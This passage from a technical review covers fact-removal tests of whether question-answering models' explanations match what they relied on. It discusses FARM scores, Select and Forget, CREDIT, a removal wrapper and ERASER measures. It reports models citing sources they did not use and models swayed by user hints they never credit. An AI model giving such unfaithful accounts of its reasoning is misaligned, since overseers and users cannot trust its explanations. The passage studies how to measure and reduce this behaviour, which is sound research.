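| Single removal | 4 | 42 |
| Greedy order | 7 | 159 |
| Smallest set of up to k facts, worst case | 8 | 112,792 |

Removing facts in a random order takes as much computation as using any other fixed order, but the tester has to repeat it several times to get a reliable average. Searching for the smallest set of facts whose removal changes the answer takes little computation if one fact is enough, but a lot if no small set is. Without a limit on the size of the set, there are about 2.2 trillion possible combinations of 41 sentences.

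*AttriBoT* (2024) reduces the computation needed for single removal by starting with paragraphs. For a document with ten paragraphs, it removes each in turn and keeps the two whose removal most changed the probability of the model's response. It then removes single sentences from a context containing only those two paragraphs. If each HotpotQA paragraph has about four sentences, this takes around 20 runs instead of 42, and nearly half of them use a much shorter text. The method can miss an important sentence if removing its whole paragraph had little effect.

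### Details that change the result

When a tester deletes a fact and runs the model again, the model produces new relevance ratings. The tester can ignore these and keep the original ranking, as Samek and colleagues did, or use them to choose the next deletion. If the model in the example rated C above B after A is deleted, a tester using the new ratings would delete C second, and the answer would change at k = 2 instead of k = 3.

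*Evaluating the Faithfulness of Importance Measures in NLP* (2021) retrains the model and recomputes the ranking after every round of deletions, to find information that becomes important only after the tester deletes another source of it. In a fact-removal test, however, the new ranking may put a sentence at the top that the model did not originally cite, and deleting that sentence would not test the original explanation. A tester who recomputes the ranking should therefore rank only the facts that the model originally cited.

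An answer can change and then change back, so instead of following FARM's rule, a tester could count an answer as changed if it differed from the original at any step up to k. The share of changed answers can then never fall as k rises, and the tester needs fewer runs because testing on each question can stop at the first change.

But more steps also give the answer more chances to change by accident. If each of four reduced contexts had an independent 10% chance of producing a different answer, 34% of answers would change at some step. The real increase would be smaller, because the contexts share most of their sentences. It would still affect c_irr more than c_rel, because the tester usually deletes more uncited facts than cited ones.

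The order of deletion matters much more for uncited facts, because the tester removes only a few of them. Schuff and colleagues do not specify this order. If they used decreasing relevance here too, they started with the sentences that only just missed being cited, which are the most likely to include silent facts. If they used increasing relevance, they started with the sentences the model ranked lowest, probably from unrelated articles. If the order was random, the chance of deleting one particular sentence out of 39 is about 10% at k = 4.

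The improved baseline had a c_rel(4) of 77% and a c_irr(4) of 16%, which gives a FARM(4) of 66%. If a more lenient order reduced c_irr to 2%, the same model would score 76%. Anyone reproducing the published figures needs to find the removal order in the code. For a new test, starting with the near misses is the stricter choice, and a random order is a useful second measurement.

### Choosing k

Schuff and colleagues chose k = 4 because, they write, it is the highest number of facts in any annotated explanation in HotpotQA. However, the annotation for the question about the album "Apple" lists five. Four is still a sensible limit for most explanations, although it is based on the facts annotators marked, not the facts models cite. If a model cites six facts, removing four leaves two, which may be enough to preserve its answer. The reason for choosing four also doesn't apply to uncited facts,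 so the limit is arbitrary for them.

The choice of k affects which model scores higher. Schuff and colleagues compared the improved baseline with two models of their own. One hides uncited facts from the part that answers, and they trained the other with a penalty for mismatched answers and explanations. The first scores higher than the second on FARM(4), at 75.5% to 73.3%, but the second scores higher on FARM(1).

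Plotting the whole curve avoids having to choose how many facts to remove, but a single number makes models easier to compare. For facts, the equivalent of the area used by Samek and colleagues is the average of c_rel(k) from k = 0 to 4. This average is 0.4 if c_rel rises evenly from 0 to 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8. It is also 0.4 if c_rel jumps to 0.5 at the first deletion and stays there, in which case the top-ranked fact accounts for every change. Because the average doesn't distinguish these cases, it should appear alongside the curve.

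A fixed k causes another problem when contexts differ in length. *A Multilingual Perspective Towards the Evaluation of Attribution Methods* (2022) notes that scores are not comparable across datasets if the number of deleted words depends on the dataset. It uses an existing remedy, deleting the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of words and averaging the results. The smaller percentages are less useful for deleting sentences, because 1% of a 41-sentence context is less than one sentence and 5% is only two.

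Testers can also report how much they had to remove before the answer first changed. The survey *Towards Transparent AI* (2025) includes this measure as the average share of a text that a tester has to delete, most important parts first, to change the prediction. It also includes a test that deletes only the most important item.

*A Comparative Study of Faithfulness Metrics for Model Interpretability Methods* (Chan, Kong and Liang, 2022) found that these two measures were the worst of six at distinguishing real explanations from random ones. The best two average the drop in probability over the five percentages above, one after deleting the important words and the other after keeping only those words. The experiments used sentiment and topic classification and deleted single words. Deleting a sentence removes much more information, so counting changed answers may work better for facts. Still,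 the result is a reason to record probabilities where they are available.

### Long explanations

A longer explanation leaves fewer uncited facts to test. A model that cites its whole context has a c_irr of 0, but explanation length starts to affect c_irr well before that point. If a model lowers the rating it requires for citing a sentence, it first adds the sentences that had just missed the cutoff, which are the uncited facts most likely to affect the answer. This may correct a real omission, but c_irr is then measured on sentences that were never likely to affect the answer.

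The effect of explanation length on c_rel depends on how many sentences the tester deletes. Suppose an answer depends on one of 41 sentences and a model chooses its citations at random. If the model cites two sentences and the tester deletes both, the chance of deleting the sentence that matters, and so changing the answer, is 5%. If it cites four or more and the tester deletes four, the chance is 10%, however long the explanation is. But if it cites 20 and the tester deletes them all, the chance is 49%. Limiting the test to k deletions therefore prevents a model from raising c_rel by giving very long explanations, provided that it cannot put the important facts at the top of its ranking.

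*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) addresses a similar problem when comparing explanations made of single words with explanations made of longer phrases. It deletes the same number of tokens for every type of explanation and adds a baseline that deletes randomly chosen tokens. In a fact-removal test, the tester could delete as many uncited facts as cited ones for each question, so that deleting a two-sentence explanation is compared with deleting two other sentences instead of four. This is impossible when a model cites more than half of its context, unless the tester deletes only part of the explanation.

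## Models built to tie answers to explanations, and how they scored

Schuff and colleagues used FARM to test two ways of tying a model's answers more closely to its explanations. One changes the network so that the part that answers receives only the facts in the explanation, while the other only adds a penalty to the training error. They applied both to Qi and colleagues' improved version of the HotpotQA baseline, published in 2019, and tested the resulting models on HotpotQA's development questions in the distractor setting. These models, from 2020 and earlier, are recurrent networks, which process a text word by word. Language models have since replaced them for this kind of work, so the scores are mainly of historical interest.

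### Select and Forget

Select and Forget is the model with the changed network. It works in four steps:

1. Turn every word of the question and context into a vector (a list of numbers). The model does this twice, producing one set of vectors for rating sentences and another for answering.
2. Use the first set to predict which sentences are relevant. These sentences are the explanation.
3. In the second set, replace the vectors of all other sentences with zeros.
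4. Predict the answer from the question and whatever remains of the context.

In the Ghanzi example, Select and Forget would have zeroed the vectors of the uncited sentence on the size of the Kalahari, so it would normally have to cite that sentence to return "900000 km²".

The disadvantage is that a mistake in the selection carries over to the answer. When the explanation contained all the annotated facts, Select and Forget gave exactly the right answer 50.4% of the time, close to the improved baseline's 51.5%. When the explanation contained none of them, Select and Forget did so 20.6% of the time and the baseline 25.8%. These last two figures come from only about 130 and 160 questions, because both models nearly always cite at least one annotated fact. Over all questions, answer-F1 fell from 63.8 to 60.0.

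### The coupling regularizer

The second approach adds a term to the training error, called a regularizer. It depends on two quantities: p_a, the probability the model gives to the correct answer, and p_e, the probability it gives to the annotated supporting facts. The term assigns a cost to each combination of right or wrong answer and annotated or other explanation, then weights the costs by their probabilities:

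J = p_a × [p_e × 0 + (1 − p_e) × c₁] + (1 − p_a) × [p_e × c₂ + (1 − p_e) × c₃]

Schuff and colleagues chose the costs by trying 100 random settings between 0 and 5. They kept the setting that put the largest share of answers inside the explanation. They did this once for the improved baseline and once for a combination of the regularizer with Select and Forget. (The paper prints the third cost as a second c₁, presumably a misprint for c₃.)

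| Case | Cost | Regularized model | Combination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answer, annotated facts | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Correct answer, other facts | c₁ | 4.96 | 1.18 |
| Wrong answer, annotated facts | c₂ | 2.02 | 0.24 |
| Wrong answer, other facts | c₃ | 3.10 | 1.61 |

These penalties are odd for a term meant to reward coupling. The annotated facts rarely explain a wrong answer, so one would expect a larger penalty in the third case than in the fourth. The search found the opposite for both models, so citing the annotated facts lowers the penalty whether the answer is right or wrong.

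The regularized model's loss term does link the two outputs in another way. If p_e is 0.2, the loss is 0.8 × 4.96 = 3.97 for a correct answer and 0.2 × 2.02 + 0.8 × 3.10 = 2.88 for a wrong one. The term then pushes the model away from the correct answer, because the model is unlikely to cite the facts that support it. Above a p_e of about 0.48, the term pushes the model toward the correct answer. In the combination, a correct answer has the lower loss at every p_e from 0 to 1, so the term rewards right answers and annotated facts. These calculations treat p_e as a probability, the product of the annotated facts' ratings. Schuff and colleagues used a sum instead of the product in their experiments, and a sum can exceed 1, so the calculations describe the trained models only approximately.

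Because p_e covers only the annotated facts, the term does not penalize citing extra sentences, which probably explains why the regularized model cited more of them. Its recall on supporting facts rose from 85.3% to 93.3%, while precision fell from 78.0% to 66.8%.

### The scores

The table below gives all five FARM(4) scores from the paper, as percentages, with the plain difference between the two shares added.

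| Model | c_rel(4) | c_irr(4) | FARM(4) | c_rel − c_irr | LocA | Joint-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA baseline (Yang-2018) | 62.50 | 24.81 | 50.08 | 37.69 | 44.78 | 41.12 |
| Improved baseline (Qi-2019) | 77.06 | 16.39 | 66.20 | 60.67 | 60.49 | 52.51 |
| Regularized model | 81.69 | 11.41 | 73.32 | 70.28 | 67.92 | 49.66 |
| Select and Forget | 86.05 | 13.91 | 75.54 | 72.14 | 70.60 | 50.71 |
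| Combination | 84.58 | 10.36 | 76.64 | 74.22 | 75.56 | 48.99 |

Joint-F1 ranks the improved baseline first, but FARM, LocA and the plain difference all rank it below the three new models. A developer who chose by joint-F1 would therefore have picked the model with the weakest coupling of the last four.

The new models scored lower on joint-F1 for different reasons. Select and Forget gave worse answers, although its supporting-fact F1 rose slightly, from 79.3 to 80.1. The regularized model answered almost as well as before, but the extra sentences in its explanations lowered its joint-F1. Whether better coupling is worth losing four points of answer-F1 depends on how much it helps the people who read the explanations. Schuff and colleagues investigated this in a user study.

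With 7,405 questions, sampling error cannot explain gains of 7 to 10 points over the improved baseline. The combination's lead of 1.1 points over Select and Forget is much less certain. Schuff and colleagues report only one result per model, so the variation between training runs is unknown. Also, neither of these two models is better on both shares. Select and Forget's answers changed more often than the combination's when cited facts were removed, which is better, but also when uncited facts were removed, which is worse.

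Part of the regularized model's gain may come from its longer explanations, which can raise c_rel and lower c_irr. Recall divided by precision roughly estimates how many sentences a model cites for each one the annotators marked. This ratio is 1.1 for the improved baseline and 1.4 for the regularized model, or about 2.6 and 3.4 sentences per question. Select and Forget cites about as many sentences as the improved baseline, so its gain is better evidence of stronger coupling between answers and explanations.

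LocA is weaker evidence for the two models with a regularizer, because Schuff and colleagues chose the regularizer's penalties using the share of answers that fell inside the explanation, which is the numerator of LocA. They did not use FARM to choose the penalties.

The largest gain in the table is the 16 points between the two baselines, neither of which is built to tie its answers to its explanations. The improved baseline is better at both tasks, with answer-F1 up by 6 points and supporting-fact F1 up by 11. When a model copies the right answer and cites the right sentences, the sentences usually support the answer, because annotators chose them for that purpose. FARM doesn't use the annotations, but a model can still raise its score by matching them more often.

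### Why uncited facts still affect Select and Forget

Removing up to four uncited facts changed 13.91% of Select and Forget's answers, or about 1,030, though none would have changed if the model answered only from the facts it cites. Removing up to four cited facts should have changed nearly all of its answers, but 13.95% stayed the same. Schuff and colleagues do not explain these figures, so the explanations below are inferences from how the model works.

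One likely cause is that the model zeroes out sentences only after it has encoded the whole context. Jain, Pinter and colleagues point out that in a network that reads in both directions, a word's vector may contain information from every other word in the text (*Learning to Faithfully Rationalize by Construction*, 2020). Suppose the model cites the sentence on the size of the Kalahari but not the one that places Ghanzi there. Zeroing out the uncited sentence removes its vectors, but the vectors of the cited one may still contain information from it. Deleting the uncited sentence from the text removes that information too, which can change the answer.

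The explanation can also change, because the model rates the sentences again on the shorter text. A sentence that barely qualified may drop out when four others are removed, which leaves the second part of the model with different facts to answer from.

Some of these changes may reveal a real dependence on uncited facts. The selecting part may have needed the fact that Ghanzi is in the Kalahari to pick out the Kalahari sentence. If it then passes on only the sentence with the area, the answering part has just one figure to copy, so the selection has in effect decided the answer. *What to Learn, and How* (2021) warns that information can leak between the two parts this way when a developer trains them together.

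Some answers may also stay the same when the cited facts are removed because the model selects other sentences that support the same answer. A "yes" or "no" answer can stay the same by luck, since it has only one likely alternative, and explanations of more than four sentences keep some of their facts.

The model may also take answers from article titles. The tester does not delete titles, since they are not facts, and Select and Forget may not zero them out either. The locations of the answers fit this explanation. The share from uncited sentences was 1.53%, down 10.0 points from the improved baseline's 11.55%, but the share from cited sentences rose by only 4.2 points. The other 5.8 points went to copied titles and answers of "yes" or "no". The paper does not separate these, so it isn't clear how many answers moved to titles.

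The remaining 1.53%, about 113 answers, came from sentences that should have been unavailable to the answering part of the model. It can apparently still select text whose vectors are all zeros.

Select and Forget eliminated nearly 90% of the answers copied from uncited sentences, but c_irr fell by only 2.5 points. Either most of the answer changes that c_irr counts have other causes, or the test seldom deletes the uncited sentence that the answer came from.

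A tester could separate these causes by keeping the original selection fixed while deleting uncited sentences. If the answer still changed, the information must have reached it through the encodings. A developer could prevent this by encoding the selected sentences again on their own. FRESH, the method of Jain and colleagues, uses this principle. One model rates the words of a text by importance, an extractor turns the ratings into a short excerpt, and a separate classifier makes the decision. The classifier trains and runs only on excerpts, so nothing else in the text can reach it. Jain and colleagues found that FRESH also predicted better than models whose two parts learn together, though they tested it on text classification, not on questions with copied answers.

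Even FRESH could have a c_irr above zero. It guarantees that the classifier uses only the excerpt, but the extractor takes the whole text as input, so deleting an unselected sentence could change which excerpt it selects.

### Training on the results of removal

Select and Forget learned which facts to cite from human annotations. Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2021) showed in *Robustifying Multi-hop Question Answering through Pseudo-Evidentiality Training* that removing facts can provide such labels without annotators. They wanted to stop models from guessing the right answer without the evidence for it. For example, a model asked which country became independent when World War II ended may answer "Korea" after reading only that Korea became independent in 1945, because Korea is the only country in the text.

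Their method requires the correct answers but no marked sentences. It first trains a question-answering model for three rounds, then uses that model to find the evidence for each training question. The search starts with the sentence that contains the answer and adds one sentence at a time, choosing the sentence S with the highest value of

P(answer | E + S) − P(answer | context without E + S)

Here E is the evidence found so far. The first term is high if the model is confident when it reads only E and S. The second is low if the model loses confidence when both are removed. The search stops when the value falls below zero or E reaches five sentences.

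The evidence found this way contained 87% of the annotated supporting facts in the training questions, and 61% of its sentences were annotated. It averaged 3.6 sentences, against 2.4 in the annotation. In a comparison of evidence-selection methods, removing and adding sentences together reached an F1 of 69.4, against 54.1 for an earlier method that only added them, which is a good reason to measure the effect of removing evidence as well as including it.

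Training then continues with this evidence as positive examples. The negative examples contain the answer but lack part of the evidence. For example, they may include the answer sentence alone or place it among unrelated paragraphs. Lowering the model's confidence on these could also lower it on the positive examples. Lee and colleagues therefore added a second predictor that learns to answer the negative examples, and trained the main predictor to differ from it.

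On HotpotQA's development questions, the full model had an answer-F1 of 70.2, against 68.7 for a baseline trained on single paragraphs. On a harder set of 1,653 questions, it scored 44.6 to the baseline's 30.1. But Lee and colleagues built that set by excluding every question the baseline could answer from one paragraph, which puts the baseline at a disadvantage. Comparing versions of their own model is fairer. Leaving out the positive examples lowered the score on the harder set to 40.8, and leaving out the negative ones as well made almost no difference, so the evidence found by removal and addition raised the score by about four points.

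Lee and colleagues did not calculate FARM, but one of their results resembles a removal test. Their model scored 68.1 on the full set of questions when given pairs of paragraphs, but 32.6 when given single paragraphs, which never contain all the evidence. The baseline scored 68.7 with single paragraphs. It was trained on single paragraphs, but the new model's answers still depended much more on having both parts of the evidence.

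In October 2026, Zhou, Sang and colleagues used removal to train the explanation instead of the answer, in *Did the Model Use That?* Their method, CREDIT, teaches a language model to end its response with a line naming the outside information it relied on, or "none". The information might be a user's suggestion, a retrieved passage, a tool's output or another AI's answer.

To label an example, they withhold one piece of information and sample four new answers. If the original answer did not match the answer that piece supported, the piece counts as non-influential. If it did match, the piece counts as influential when at most one of the new answers matches, and non-influential when at least three do. They discard the example when exactly two match. They then correct the last line of the model's response to agree with the label, leave its reasoning and answer unchanged, and fine-tune the model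 on the corrected responses.

Zhou and colleagues measure success by balanced accuracy, the average of the share of influential pieces that the model credits and the share of non-influential pieces that it leaves uncredited. A model that credits pieces at random scores 0.5. For user suggestions, training with CREDIT raised the score of Qwen3-8B, a small open model, from 0.49 to 0.86. On a larger set of questions, the trained Qwen3-8B scored 0.79, while eleven frontier models without this training scored between 0.50 and 0.66.

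A simple rule that credits the user whenever the answer agrees with the suggestion could also do well on this measure. The harder cases are therefore those where the two agree, since the model might have given the same answer anyway. On these, Qwen3-8B's score rose from 0.49 to 0.77. Its score barely changed, from 0.62 to 0.63, on notes in the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions), a type missing from its training data.

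Balanced accuracy starts with the pieces whose removal changed the answer and counts how many the model credited, while FARM's c_rel starts with the facts the model cited and checks whether removing them changed the answer. Converting one figure into the other requires knowing how often removing a piece changes the answer.

### Removing uncited facts before answering

CREDIT adjusts the explanation to fit the answer. A month earlier, *A Removal Based Approach to Improve LLM Faithfulness at Test-Time* (Luo, Nahian and colleagues, 2026) introduced a method that does the reverse, called the removal wrapper. The wrapper asks a language model for an answer and an explanation. A second language model then finds and deletes any information in the question that the explanation does not credit. The first model answers the shortened question in a new conversation, and the user receives only this second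 response.

The wrapper uses half of the fact-removal test to produce its answers. It removes the uncited facts, as in the test for c_irr (how often the answer changes without them), and keeps the answer the model then gives. Because it deletes text before the model encodes anything, it also avoids one weakness of Select and Forget.

Luo and colleagues first tested the method on multiple-choice questions that included a hint from the user, such as a stated preference for one option. They used questions on which the hint had changed the model's answer to the suggested option, 100 for Qwen3.5-9B and 86 for Gemma-4-12B. Their main measure is the correlation between how much each piece of information affects the answer and how often explanations credit it. The method raised this correlation from 0.27 to 0.87 for Qwen and from 0.34 to 0.92 for Gemma. Telling the models to ignore the user's opinion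 raised it only to 0.48 for Qwen and 0.57 for Gemma.

Among answers that a hint had changed, the share of explanations that mentioned the hint rose from 0.23 and 0.12 to 1. This third figure adds no evidence because, as Luo and colleagues note, it follows from the method. The wrapper deletes every hint that the explanation doesn't mention.

The results were weaker on 100 questions from BBQ, a collection designed to bring out social biases. The correlation rose from 0.78 to 0.79 for Qwen3.5-9B, from 0.73 to 0.80 for Qwen3.5-27B, and from 0.62 to 0.82 for Gemma, with wide and overlapping margins of error. The number of influential but uncredited pieces rose from 15 to 16 for Qwen3.5-9B, but fell from 12 to 6 for Qwen3.5-27B and from 19 to 10 for Gemma.

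Luo and colleagues trace this failure to inconsistent explanations. Two explanations from Qwen3.5-9B for the same question differed 11.4% of the time on whether a given piece mattered, compared with 7.7% and 6.2% for the other two models. The wrapper therefore deleted different pieces on each run, and the model's answers varied with what was left. Select and Forget may have a similar problem if it selects different facts when the text gets shorter.

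The wrapper keeps everything the explanation credits, including unused facts. Luo and colleagues therefore also combined it with a method that splits the question into parts and answers each separately. The combination gave the highest correlations for the two Qwen models, 0.89 and 0.84, and reduced Qwen3.5-9B's uncredited pieces from 15 to 6.

Changing the answer to match the explanation makes sense when the uncredited information should not have counted, such as a job candidate's gender. It is riskier when a model reads documents to find a fact. In the Ghanzi example, the wrapper would delete the uncited sentence on the size of the Kalahari, and the model might then answer "117,910 km²", which would agree with the explanation but be wrong. None of the measures Luo and colleagues used would detect this, because they do not check whether answers are correct.

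### No FARM scores for recent models

Nobody appears to have published a FARM score for a language model from 2025 or 2026. Recent papers that use removal usually define their own scores. *When Do Explanations Help In-Context Learning?* (2026), for example, deletes all the keywords identified as important and asks the model again. If the model does not recognize that it lacks information, the score is 0. Otherwise, the test deletes the keywords one at a time to measure how much the prediction depends on each. If a model guessed a different answer after the first deletion, FARM would count the answer as changed, but this test would give a score of 0.

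The 76.64 scored by the best model from 2020 therefore can't be compared with any score for a current model. The correlation of 0.87 and the balanced accuracy of 0.86 measure different things, on different questions. To find out whether current language models tie their answers more closely to their explanations, someone would have to run the original test on them, with the same questions and the same rules for deleting facts and comparing answers.

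## What a changed answer shows about faithfulness

A removal test shows how a model's answers respond to deletions. It shows that an explanation is faithful only under certain assumptions about how the model uses what it reads. Schuff and colleagues claimed only to measure coupling, and Schuff later called FARM a "proxy score". When discussing explanation quality, Schuff assumes that explanations are faithful and refers readers to *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) for how to evaluate faithfulness.

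### Faithfulness, plausibility and correctness

Jacovi and Goldberg call an explanation faithful if it accurately reflects how the model reached its prediction, and plausible if it convinces people. An explanation can have either quality without the other. For example, a text generator trained on human-written explanations and attached to a classifier may produce convincing output, but nothing guarantees that the output matches how the classifier works. This could do serious harm in a courtroom, where a judge might believe that the explanation shows how the model really reached its prediction that a defendant will reoffend.

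Jacovi and Goldberg argue that tests of faithfulness should not use people's opinions of an explanation, because anyone who could tell whether it was faithful would already understand the model. They also argue against using human annotations, which reflect what a model ought to rely on. FARM uses neither, but supporting-fact F1 uses human annotations.

They also warn against judging faithfulness by how much an explanation helps users. They imagine a system that highlights random content words when its prediction is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would do better with these highlights, even though the highlighted words would have nothing to do with the prediction.

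Faithfulness is also separate from correctness. A model can give a wrong answer and faithfully cite the sentence it misread, or give a right answer and cite a sentence it never used. In *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024) describe a model that answers "Berlin" when asked for the capital of Germany and cites a document that names Berlin as the capital. The citation is faithful if the model took the answer from the document. If the model already knew the answer and then looked for a document to support it, the citation is correct but unfaithful. Wallat and colleagues call this post-rationalization. The output is the same in both cases, so a reader can't tell from it which one occurred.

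Their formal definition is stricter than Jacovi and Goldberg's because it requires a cited document both to support the statement and to causally affect it. A citation of a misread document would therefore not count as faithful. FARM is closer to the broader definition because it gives credit whenever an answer depends on a cited fact, even if the fact doesn't support the answer.

To look for post-rationalization, Wallat and colleagues had Command R+, a language model trained to cite its sources, answer questions from five retrieved documents. They then copied a short phrase from the answer, such as "Emperor penguin", into another document and ran the model again. When that document was one the model had retrieved but not cited, the model now cited it for the phrase in 57% of cases. When the document was chosen at random, the model did so in 12% of cases.

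Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, repeated the test on a much smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. In one case, the model correctly answered that Heath Ledger played the Joker and cited an article about Ledger. Khan and Bhuyan then added four words from the answer to a plot summary of a Batman television episode. The model gave the same answer but cited the episode. The model switched its citation in this way for 9% to 15% of statements on three sets of Wikipedia questions, and for 3% on a set based on other web pages. These rates are not directly comparable with the 57%, because the two experiments used different models and chose the planted words differently, and because Wallat and colleagues counted only the answers in which the original phrase reappeared.

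A moved citation shows that matching words can determine what a model cites. The original citation is therefore weak evidence of where the answer came from. It could still be right, since the model may have taken Ledger's name from the article about him both times.

Khan and Bhuyan also tested three versions of the model that other researchers had trained with rewards for correct answers. None post-rationalized noticeably less than the original, although the experiment could have missed differences smaller than about seven percentage points.

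### The argument behind the test

Planting text tests whether the citation changes, while removing facts tests whether the answer does. To get from changed answers to a conclusion about faithfulness, a tester needs an argument like this one:

1. If the model relied on a fact, removing it changes the answer.
2. If the model did not rely on a fact, removing it leaves the answer unchanged.
3. Therefore, the pattern of changed and unchanged answers shows whether the explanation names the facts the model relied on.

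Here, a model relies on a fact if the information in it contributed to the answer. Testers who conclude that a model relied on a fact because removing it changed the answer are assuming that removing a fact the model didn't rely on never changes the answer. If they also take an unchanged answer to mean that the model didn't rely on the fact, they are assuming that removing a fact it did rely on always changes the answer.

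Removing a fact the model used does not always change its answer. Suppose the model took "Berlin" from the document. If the tester deletes the document, the model may still answer "Berlin" because it also learned the fact in training. According to Wallat and colleagues, if someone alters the relevant information in a faithfully cited document, the model should either change its statement or reach the same statement in another way, such as from other evidence or from memory. A removal test that records only the answer cannot detect that the model reached it differently.

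The first premise therefore holds only if the model cannot reach the same answer another way, such as from a copy of the fact, from memory or by a lucky guess. The fact must also influence the model enough to change its answer, not just its confidence in that answer.

Removing an unused fact can also change the answer. Suppose a model has learned to copy the date in the third sentence of an article. Deleting the first sentence moves a different sentence into third place, so the answer changes, even though the model never used the information in the first sentence. Every deletion removes information, but it also shortens the text, shifts the position of what follows, and may leave a passage that reads oddly. The second premise holds only if these side effects do not influence the answer.

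Khan and Bhuyan show how misleading an edit can be without a control. In one version of their experiment, they planted words in passages that the model had already cited for a different sentence. The model then cited these passages somewhere in its answer 79% to 90% of the time. Without the planted words, the figure was 100%, because Khan and Bhuyan had chosen passages that the model had already cited. The first figure alone would have looked like a strong effect of planting. They recommend that anyone who edits an input and counts changes in the output also report the result without the edit.

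Running the model twice on the full context measures how often answers change by chance, but it doesn't measure the side effects of deleting a fact. The share c_irr gives a rough estimate of those side effects, although silent facts also raise it.

Even if both premises are true, FARM does not fully support the conclusion. The premises concern one fact at a time, but FARM deletes up to four together and does not test most uncited facts.

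Jacovi and Goldberg say that tests of this kind rely on what they call the linearity assumption, that some parts of an input matter more than others and each part contributes independently. They describe this assumption without endorsing it. The assumption does not fit multi-hop questions well, because a birthday helps a model only if it can tell whose birthday the question asks for.

When a model copies its answer from a sentence in the context, deleting that sentence forces the answer to change unless the same words occur elsewhere. The improved baseline of 2019 took 67% of its answers from sentences in its explanation, so forced changes probably account for most of its c_rel(4) of 77%. These forced changes confirm that the answer's text came from a cited sentence, but the answer-location score (LocA) shows this without deleting anything. They do not show whether the model used the other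 sentences it cited. For the Radiohead question, deleting only the sentence that names the singer would be more informative than also deleting his birthday.

### Necessity and sufficiency

Cited facts are necessary for an answer if the model does not give that answer without them. They are sufficient if the model gives the answer when given only those facts. The table below shows how cited facts can meet one condition but not the other, using the question about the birthday of Radiohead's singer. The model is hypothetical, and its context is its only source of information.

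| Facts cited | Answer without the cited facts | Answer from the cited facts alone | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| The singer's name, his birthday | changed | unchanged | necessary and sufficient |
| The singer's name | changed | changed | necessary only |
| The singer's name, his birthday (the context repeats both) | unchanged | unchanged | sufficient only |
| The band's home town | unchanged | changed | neither |

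FARM directly tests whether the cited facts are necessary, because c_rel is based on the share of answers that change when those facts are removed. That share does not depend on whether the explanation is complete. A model that cites only the singer's name gets the same credit as one that also cites his birthday, even though a reader could not find the answer in the shorter explanation.

The purpose of c_irr is to detect that omission, but it only partly tests whether the cited facts are sufficient. A full test would require deleting all the other facts. In a context with two cited and 39 uncited facts, deleting four uncited ones leaves 35. If the answer stays the same, the cited facts were sufficient together with those 35, any of which may have been essential. If the model cites only the singer's name, deleting four uncited facts at random will usually leave his birthday in place, and the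 test will miss the omission.

Raising k to the total number of uncited facts would turn c_irr into a full test of sufficiency and would require one more run per question. But the model would then be given two or three isolated sentences instead of ten paragraphs. Its training may have included nothing like this, so its answer could change even if the sentences contain everything it used.

An explanation that cites the whole context would usually pass both tests, so they don't remove the need to report how long explanations are.

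### Erasure and the ERASER measures

In language research, deleting part of an input or of a model's internal representation to see what it contributes is known as erasure. Li and colleagues proposed it in 2016 as a general method for studying neural networks. To measure a word's importance, they compared the model's loss on the correct label before and after deleting the word. The loss, L, is the negative logarithm of the label's probability:

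importance = (L without the word − L) / L

If deleting a word lowers the probability of the correct label from 0.9 to 0.5, the loss rises from 0.105 to 0.693, and the word's importance is 5.6. (The formula in the paper has the opposite sign, but the published scores follow this version.)

A negative score means the model did better without the word. One film review in Li and colleagues' data recommends that readers "skip work to see it at the first opportunity", and the word "skip" scored −0.83, presumably because it usually signals a bad review. The model relied on the word even though it was misleading, so a faithful explanation would have to include "skip". They could tell the word was harmful because they measured its effect on the correct label. FARM measures the effect on the model's own answer instead, so it treats helpful and misleading facts alike.

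DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, developed separate erasure measures for necessity and sufficiency. ERASER is a benchmark of seven datasets in which people have marked the evidence for each correct label. Let p(x) be the probability that a model gives to its original answer after reading the full text x. If r is the explanation, p(x without r) is the probability of that same answer after the tester deletes the explanation, and p(r) is its probability when the model reads only the explanation. The two measures are:

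comprehensiveness = p(x) − p(x without r)

sufficiency = p(x) − p(r)

High comprehensiveness is good because it means the model loses confidence without the explanation. Sufficiency measures the confidence lost when the model reads only the explanation, so a low score is good, despite the name.

The name "comprehensiveness" can also mislead. DeYoung and colleagues intended the measure to show whether an explanation includes everything the model needed, and the score does fall if the remaining text still contains enough evidence for the answer. But if an answer depends on two facts and the explanation includes only one, deleting that one may be enough to produce a high score.

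The example below compares these measures with FARM on four invented multiple-choice questions. Each figure is the probability of the model's original answer, and "changed" means another option became more likely than that answer. The options are fixed because a model that copies its answers from the text could not give any probability to an answer deleted from it.

| Question | Full text | Without cited facts | Without four uncited facts | Cited facts alone |
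|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | 0.10 (changed) | 0.88 | 0.85 |
| B | 0.80 | 0.55 | 0.80 | 0.75 |
| C | 0.90 | 0.20 (changed) | 0.85 | 0.30 (changed) |
| D | 0.60 | 0.35 (changed) | 0.40 (changed) | 0.50 |

Average comprehensiveness is (0.80 + 0.25 + 0.70 + 0.25) / 4 = 0.50, and average sufficiency is (0.05 + 0.05 + 0.60 + 0.10) / 4 = 0.20. Removing cited facts changed three of the four answers, so c_rel = 0.75. Removing uncited facts changed one, so c_irr = 0.25 and FARM = 0.75 / 1.25 = 0.60.

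Questions B and D have the same comprehensiveness, 0.25, but only D counts toward c_rel, because its original answer had a smaller lead. On question C, the sufficiency loss of 0.60 shows that the cited facts alone are not enough. c_irr does not detect this, because removing four uncited facts barely affected the answer. The ERASER measures are more informative here, but they require access to the model's probabilities.

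DeYoung and colleagues used their measures to compare ways of ranking words by importance. They averaged each measure over several cut-offs and included random rankings as a baseline. Their results show how far plausibility and faithfulness can diverge. On film reviews, rankings based on the model's attention weights matched the words people had marked better than LIME's rankings did (0.42 versus 0.28, on a scale from 0 to 1). But LIME scored higher on comprehensiveness, with 0.19 versus 0.13 for attention and 0.06 for random rankings. The same reversal occurred on five of the seven datasets. However, LIME has an advantage on comprehensiveness because it finds important words by deleting words at random, and comprehensiveness also tests words by deleting them.

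DeYoung and colleagues did not apply these measures to models that first select an excerpt and then predict from it alone. They considered such models faithful by construction, provided that the two parts are independent. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that such claims need testing like any other. Removing facts that Select and Forget had not cited still changed 14% of its answers, which supports Jacovi and Goldberg's argument.

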